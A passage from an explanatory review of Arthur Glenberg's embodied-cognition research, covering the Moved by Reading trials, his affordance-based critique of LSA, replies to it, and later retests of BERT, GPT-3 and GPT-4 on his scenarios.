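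Within that result, weaker readers benefited more than stronger ones, and easy stories worked better than hard texts. The authors conclude that EMBRACE has promise for young children with low reading skills. That may be true, but in the earlier trial only the good decoders benefited on the harder text. Subgroup findings from trials of this size are best treated as ideas to test in the next trial.

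The most recent trial gives the best evidence of transfer, though for listening rather than reading. In *Learning to Listen*, Marji, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) gave EMBRACE to four- and five-year-olds, who heard the stories instead of reading them. After four days of training, the children listened to a new story without being told to move or imagine anything. They scored 1.09 standard deviations higher than the control group on questions about it. The analysis included only 27 children, 12 of them in the trained group. The researchers also excluded the results from one practice story, on which both groups did badly, because it was far too hard for preschoolers.

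### Independent and adapted versions

Glenberg is an author of all these trials, and he and his colleagues wrote most of the stories and questions themselves. This is normal for a new method, but such studies tend to find larger effects than independent studies that use standard tests.

*Effects of a Reading Strategy Training Aimed at Improving Mental Simulation* (De Koning, Bos and colleagues, 2016) is the closest thing to an independent test of Moved by Reading. In this Dutch study, third- and fourth-graders learned to use their own memories of sights, sounds and movements to imagine that they were in the story. The course had eight half-hour lessons over four weeks and used no toys, and the researchers presented it as training for film directors. They compared 75 children who took the course with 51 who had their usual reading lessons. On a standard comprehension test, the trained third-graders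 improved more than the control group, but the fourth-graders did not. Children in both grades became more motivated to read. The course shares the aim of Moved by Reading but not its procedure, so the results support the general approach more than the use of toys.

Michael Kaschak, one of the inventors on the patent application, later adapted the idea to abstract texts. In Kaschak, Connor and Dombek (2017), *Enacted Reading Comprehension*, children pressed their hands together and slid them past each other to understand an earthquake, and then used similar gestures for the two sides of an argument and for a character's moral dilemma. The study tested whether teachers could run the lessons. It had 65 children with weak comprehension and no control group, so it can't show that the gestures helped.

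Gómez and colleagues ran a larger classroom study with 216 second- and third-graders. According to *Consensus Paper: Situated and Embodied Language Acquisition*, children understood a difficult text about friction and force better if they moved things on a screen or acted it out than if they only read it. Ligia Gómez belongs to the EMBRACE team, so the study is not independent evidence either.

Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of embodied learning on students' learning performance*, pooled 46 studies of teaching through bodily activity and found an average benefit of 0.41 standard deviations. Most of the early effects of Moved by Reading were more than twice that. The pooled studies cover many other kinds of teaching, so the average is only a rough guide, but a large independent trial of Moved by Reading would probably find smaller effects than the early ones.

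### Does a gain support the theory?

The method could work for reasons that have little to do with embodied cognition, but the control groups rule out some of these. Children in the control groups reread the sentences and can see the toys, so neither extra time with the text nor visual aids alone can explain the difference. Novelty is a less likely explanation in the 2024 trial because both groups used an iPad.

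Feedback is another possible explanation for the results of the screen versions. If a child misunderstands a sentence and puts a picture in the wrong place, it won't stay there, and she has to try again before going on. Children in the control group can keep tapping "Next" without understanding anything they read. Almost any theory of reading predicts that correcting misunderstandings will help. A fairer control group would answer a question about each sentence and learn whether the answer was right.

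Children do not have to move the toys themselves to benefit. In a 2007 study of Native American children with learning disabilities, those who watched the experimenter move the toys remembered nearly as much as those who moved them. In the groups of three, children did at least as well on sentences that the others had acted out. Glenberg suggests that watching an action activates the observer's own motor system. He also mentions a simpler explanation, that watching adds a visual memory to the memory of the words. These results fit both explanations equally well.

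The patent application discusses a similar alternative explanation, that manipulation helps children make inferences and build a mental model of the story. The inventors accept that this fits their data, but add that the model consists of traces of perception rather than abstract symbols. The three experiments don't test this added claim. Other researchers had already found that moving figures on a storyboard helped children notice contradictions in a text.

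De Koning and colleagues tried to measure whether their course worked by improving mental simulation. If it did, trained children should have shown stronger signs of simulation on two laboratory tasks, but they did not. One of these was the sentence task used to show the action-sentence compatibility effect, which later failed to replicate in adults. The lack of change may therefore reflect a poor measure, so it is only weak evidence against the theory.

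Scott Marley, who had worked with Glenberg on several of the studies, told Sparks that proving the gains came from embodying the stories would take larger studies, preferably with brain measurements. Marji and colleagues took such measurements, recording electrical activity over the motor and visual areas of children's brains while they listened, before and after training. In the trained group, children whose comprehension improved more also showed a larger increase in activity over the motor areas, with a correlation of 0.85. The control group showed no such relation. Marji and colleagues take this to mean that the trained children had learned to use these areas to help them understand.

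A correlation that high in 12 children is fragile. The researchers also discarded about a tenth of the brain readings as outliers and replaced them with estimates based partly on the children's comprehension scores. This is accepted practice, but it could bias a correlation between brain activity and comprehension. Average motor and visual activity did not rise after training. Also, a child who follows a story better may well imagine more of it as a result.

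## From testing word-statistics models to writing about ChatGPT

In the 1990s, psychologists built computer models that learned about words only from other words. They are called distributional models because they represent a word by the words that appear around it in text. Such models could never arrive at meaning, according to Glenberg's dictionary argument. Landauer and Dumais (1997) introduced one of the best-known models, Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*. LSA could pick out synonyms about as well as foreign applicants to American colleges could. Landauer and Dumais suggested that experience with words alone might be enough to learn most of what words refer to.

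In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, Glenberg and Robertson (2000) set out to show that latent semantic analysis (LSA), a word-statistics model, was not an adequate theory of meaning. They looked for sentences that people could easily tell apart but LSA could not.

### How LSA compares words

One version of LSA starts with about 30,000 encyclopedia articles. The program makes a table with a row for each of about 60,000 words and a column for each article, and records how often each word occurs in each article, on a logarithmic scale. It then uses singular value decomposition to reduce the columns to about 300, keeping the strongest patterns. Each word ends up as a vector, a list of about 300 numbers that can be pictured as an arrow.

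To compare two words, the program finds the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides by the product of the arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Two words can score high without appearing together, as long as they appear with similar words. The vector for a sentence is the average of the vectors for its words, so word order makes no difference.

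### Shirts, glasses and newspapers

If Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake, it makes sense for him to dry his feet with his shirt but not with his glasses. LSA rates *shirt* and *glasses* as about equally related to *dry*. Glenberg and Robertson explain the difference in sense by the Indexical Hypothesis: a shirt's affordances, unlike those of glasses, fit the action of drying feet.

Their first experiment had 18 scenarios of this kind, each with three endings. In one, Mike is walking into a freezing wind and can't afford a scarf, so he buys something else to cover his face. Twenty-four Wisconsin students rated how much sense each ending made, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). The table gives the averages over all the scenarios.

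| Object (in Mike's case) | LSA score, sentence with setting | LSA score, object with key word | Students' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but usable (newspaper) | 0.42 | 0.06 | 4.3 to 4.8 |
| Unusable (matchbook) | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Usual (ski mask) | 0.43 | 0.25 | 6.1 to 6.5 |

The ranges are there because half the students first rated how easy each ending was to imagine. Those ratings correlated at 0.90 or more with the ratings of sense, while the LSA scores did not reliably predict them within any of the three groups. Glenberg and Robertson take this to support the idea that people judge a sentence by working out the action. But the same students gave both ratings, so they may have marked an ending low on both scales because it struck them as silly.

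LSA could not pass this test, because the researchers had matched the sentences so that their LSA scores were equal. The test was fair, since Landauer and Dumais had used the same scores to measure a text's coherence. Because of this matching, however, the experiment shows that people use something LSA lacks, but not how often LSA would fail on ordinary text.

A second experiment, with 40 students and 17 new scenarios, addressed the concern that the unusable objects were simply odd. Each object was usable in one sentence and unusable in another. For example, Kate, cleaning up after a party, can kneel to scrape beer stains off a floor tile but not a ceiling tile, while only the ceiling tile works when she reaches up with a broom to remove gum. Students rated the usable versions at 5.3 to 5.9 and the unusable ones at 2.0 to 2.3, although their LSA scores were almost identical. LSA scores did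 correlate modestly, at 0.49, with the ratings of the unusable versions.

In the third experiment, 42 students read sentences with unusual verbs, such as "She booked the leg". In one story, Lori has a table with one short leg and notices a pile of books. In another, she bangs her leg while hunting for a textbook. After the first kind of story, students gave the intended meaning 96% of the time, both for newly invented verbs and for familiar verbs in a new sense. After the second kind, they gave it 32% of the time for invented verbs and 13% for familiar ones. LSA scores were about the same for both kinds of story. Among the sentences that students could understand, higher LSA scores were associated with lower ratings.

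Glenberg and Robertson considered several defences of LSA. One was that they had used the wrong collection of texts. In reply, they tested a sentence about classical conditioning on a version of LSA trained on an encyclopedia that covers the subject. This version scored "pairing two types of stimuli" at 0.36 and the absurd "pairing two types of Pavlov" at 0.38.

They also made the much bolder claim that no system of ungrounded symbols could ever tell sensible new combinations from nonsense. For example, a program that reasons from facts might infer that a matchbook is cardboard, that cardboard can become newsprint and that newsprint can cover a face. With enough facts, it would accept combinations that people reject. They examined four such procedures and found a fault in each, but this does not rule out other procedures. A program might learn from a great deal of text which chains of reasoning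 people find sensible.

### The replies

Curt Burgess had helped create a similar model called HAL, which counts words that occur together within a moving ten-word window. In *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (Burgess, 2000), he objected that Glenberg and Robertson had tested the model without giving it the relevant experience. He also thought it wrong to judge a model of how people represent words by how well it processes sentences.

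Glenberg and Robertson had anticipated the second objection by quoting Landauer's claim that LSA does model how word meanings combine. The first objection is harder to answer. It supports Glenberg's view if the missing experience is of handling newspapers, but if the missing experience is only more text, the answer is to train a model on more text and test it again.

Landauer gave his view of embodiment before the experiments, in the commentary *Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), a disembodied learning machine, acquires human word meaning* (Landauer, 1999). He thought that supporters of embodiment exaggerated its importance, and offered LSA as a counterexample to the claim that humanlike knowledge requires a human body. In *On what Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA/LSI) does and doesn't do* (Landauer, 2003), he called LSA's success without grounding "puzzling", but reported that both LSA and people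 can learn some facts about perception from language alone, such as how colours are arranged in the colour circle. He admitted that connecting the model to the real world might be an intractable practical problem.

In a chapter of the *Handbook of Latent Semantic Analysis* (Landauer, McNamara and Dennis), Landauer later named Glenberg and Robertson among his opponents. He wrote that LSA's similarities between things such as birds, chairs and colours match people's judgments quite well in many cases and moderately well in others, which he expected because text "lacks eyes, ears, and fingers". He thereby conceded that perception contributes something, but left open how much.

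As a remedy, Landauer and Dumais had proposed in 1997 to add pictures with and without rabbits to the table so that LSA could learn which ones go with the word *rabbit*. Glenberg and Robertson objected that the program would first have to identify which pictures contained rabbits. That was true of LSA, but the objection no longer applies to all programs, because later ones learned to match video frames to a transcript.

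### Two-wheeled vehicles without names

The scenarios showed that one model failed. Glenberg and Mehta (2008), in *Constraint on covariation*, asked instead whether people can get meaning from covariation, or which things tend to occur together. They coded 29 features, such as whether a vehicle was noisy or needed keys, for 102 two-wheeled vehicles seen around the Wisconsin campus, including bicycles, scooters, mopeds and motorcycles. On the computer screen, the features appeared only as unnamed buttons that lit up together in the patterns of the real vehicles.

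In the first experiment, 43 students studied the patterns for about half an hour on average and passed two tests on them. They then had to choose what they had been studying from six options, including furniture, mammals and celestial objects. Only 5% chose the correct answer, two-wheeled vehicles, compared with 12% of the 33 students who had seen no patterns and were guessing. The researchers then revealed most of the names and asked which options fitted the remaining buttons. Students who had studied the patterns were no better than the guessers at choosing an option of the right general kind, motorised or human-powered. A second experiment, in which about half the features had names from the start, gave the same result.

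The students in the first experiment may not have learned much. They could pass each test with nine correct answers out of twelve and could keep retaking it. Glenberg and Mehta calculate that someone who guessed would have a 31% chance of passing within five attempts. But students needed about eight attempts on average to pass the harder test, and a guesser's chance of passing within eight is about 45%. The comparison with LSA is also uneven, because LSA had tens of thousands of words and texts. The experiments show that people cannot easily get meaning from the patterns deliberately in half an hour, but they don't show that the patterns contain no meaning.

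Glenberg and Mehta also argued that the distributional account reverses cause and effect. Words appear together because they are useful for describing the same objects and events, so meaning produces the patterns. This is plausible, but it may still be possible for a learner to infer meaning from the patterns. If the way people use objects affects what they write, a program with enough text might learn something about that use.

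A better reason for their doubt was that human goals are open-ended. They borrowed an example from Robert French: a credit card can rule a straight line, serve as a fan or make an annoying noise on a blackboard. These uses depend on the card's physical properties, and past sentences about credit cards may not mention them. They did not dismiss word patterns altogether. Someone who hears that a hare is like a rabbit with long hind legs can use bodily knowledge of rabbits to imagine a hare and infer that it runs fast.

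### Against the computer metaphor

Glenberg made the same case to a wider public in *Thinking With the Body*, a 2008 piece for *Scientific American*. He contrasted embodied cognition with the common comparison of the mind to a computer, and supported his case with research on reading. People who had read about a balloon in the air responded faster to a picture of an inflated balloon than to a picture of a deflated one, which suggests they had drawn on experience with real balloons.

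He was much more confident in *Few Believe the World is Flat* (2015), where he predicted that "soon few will believe human thinking is computer-like". He compared that belief to the belief that the sun goes round the earth. He argued that if thought consisted of abstract symbols, something would have to connect it to the body to control action, and that nobody had explained this connection much better than Descartes, who proposed the pineal gland.

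The essay's claims are more cautious than its title. Glenberg concedes that experiments probably can't prove that abstract symbols play no part in thought. He also concedes that they can show only that activity in the brain's systems for movement and sensation affects thinking, not that it is thinking. He relies instead on simplicity, arguing that if embodied processes explain the evidence, there is no need to add abstract ones. That argument depends on the quality of the evidence, which in this essay included the action-sentence compatibility effect, a finding that later failed to replicate.

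He mainly criticized rule-following computers, whereas later language models learned from examples. But those models still learned about words from other words, so the dictionary argument applied to them as much as to LSA.

### The 2022 retest

Cameron Jones, a doctoral student at the University of California San Diego, and five colleagues repeated the first experiment with newer models. Glenberg was not an author, but he gave them the original scenarios and commented on the research. Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) tested three models in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*. BERT had learned from about 3 billion words and RoBERTa from about 30 billion. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was much larger and had learned from 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

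Such models assign a probability to each word in its context. The researchers converted each probability into surprisal, its negative base-2 logarithm. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10. If a model had learned what objects can be used for, its surprisal should be higher for *glasses* than for *shirt* in the sentence about drying feet.

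On average across the 18 scenarios, GPT-3 partly separated the usable objects from the unusable ones. BERT and RoBERTa showed no reliable difference between the two. GPT-3's result counts against the boldest claim of 2000, because the model was trained only on text. Jones and colleagues say that it undermines the conclusion that word statistics cannot capture affordances.

They then asked whether GPT-3 could account for human judgments. They recruited 142 students and kept the results of 123, each of whom rated only one version of each scenario. The students again found the usable objects much more sensible than the unusable ones. GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variation in these ratings, whereas knowing whether the object was usable explained 34%. People also showed a difference between the usual object, such as a towel, and an unusual one, such as a shirt, but GPT-3 showed no reliable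 difference.

However, surprisal measures how likely a wording is, and people may seldom write about something that is possible. Part of the gap may come from comparing this probability with people's judgments of whether the wording makes sense, which are not quite the same thing.

Jones and colleagues were cautious about attributing the gap between GPT-3 and people to its lack of a body, because it might also have lacked innate concepts, a capacity for deliberate reasoning or somewhere to keep intermediate results. They cited a 2012 study by Johns and Jones that added people's descriptions of objects to a distributional model and reproduced the human pattern on Glenberg's scenarios. The missing information may therefore have been perceptual, but the model received it without having a body. They expected more powerful models to keep closing the gap, and noted that even a perfect score would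 not show that people learn the same way as the models.

### The article on ChatGPT

ChatGPT, built on a version of GPT-3, came out in late 2022. In April 2023 Glenberg and Jones wrote about it for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. They began with three of the old scenarios. GPT-3 favoured a stone over a paper map for fanning coals, a hairpin over a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt, and a hamburger bun over a paper sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair. These examples make GPT-3 look worse than the full results do, though the article says it did better than the older model.

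The argument runs as follows:

1. GPT-3 learns which words tend to follow which others, and it doesn't need to get anything done in the world with its predictions.
2. People's understanding of a word includes what they can do with the thing it names. They know that a sandwich wrapper can cover hair because they have hands that fold paper, heads of about the right size and jobs with rules about hair.
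3. Statistics about language do not capture all of these uses.
4. A model without a body therefore can't work out affordances for itself. It can only "fake them" when it has met something similar in text.
5. So no language model will understand language as people do without a humanlike body, senses, purposes and ways of life.

The third and fourth steps are the weak ones, and the article reports evidence against them. GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released and had trained on images as well as text, answered all three questions correctly. Glenberg and Jones could not repeat the full analysis because GPT-4 did not provide word probabilities. They suggested that it might have encountered the examples before, or that its greater size or the images might have helped. They added that it could still fail on questions about objects with surprising uses. GPT-4 wrongly answered that a cup with its bottom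 cut off would hold water better than a light bulb with its bottom cut off, although the cup would be open at both ends and the bulb still closed at one.

The two claims here need different evidence. One is a prediction that language models will fail on uses of objects that their training text does not describe. So far, results have moved against this prediction. BERT showed no reliable sensitivity, GPT-3 showed some, and GPT-4 answered three out of three questions correctly. The cup example is a single question put to one model in early 2023. None of these results shows how the models of 2026 would do, which are far more capable. A fair test of those models would need new scenarios, because they might have been trained on the originals, which Glenberg and Robertson put online in 2000, or on the three that the 2023 article published with the answers.

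The other claim is that nothing without a humanlike body, senses and purposes can understand as people do. Glenberg and Jones can always say that the model is faking, so correct answers could never refute this claim, and wrong answers therefore give it little support. The claim rests on the view that bodily experience is part of what understanding is, which Glenberg had conceded in 2015 that experiments can't establish. Someone who rejects that view could accept every result in the article and conclude only that GPT-3 knew too little about everyday objects such as sandwich wrappers.

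Glenberg and Jones left open the possibility that machines could understand. They compared a model that learns from images to a child who learns from television, which is easier than learning from the radio but gives the child no chance to interact with the world. They called research in which language models act in physical environments or plan the movements of robots a crucial step towards embodied understanding, though it might still be a long way off. Such work is also relevant to Glenberg's question about Descartes, since it offers at least one way to connect a system trained on words to a body.

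The article ends with a warning not to think that ChatGPT understands its words, "let alone that it's sentient". Glenberg does not seem to have said more about language models in public since then, and no text of his July 2025 address in Padua appears to have been published. He also does not seem to have taken a public position on the risks or regulation of AI.
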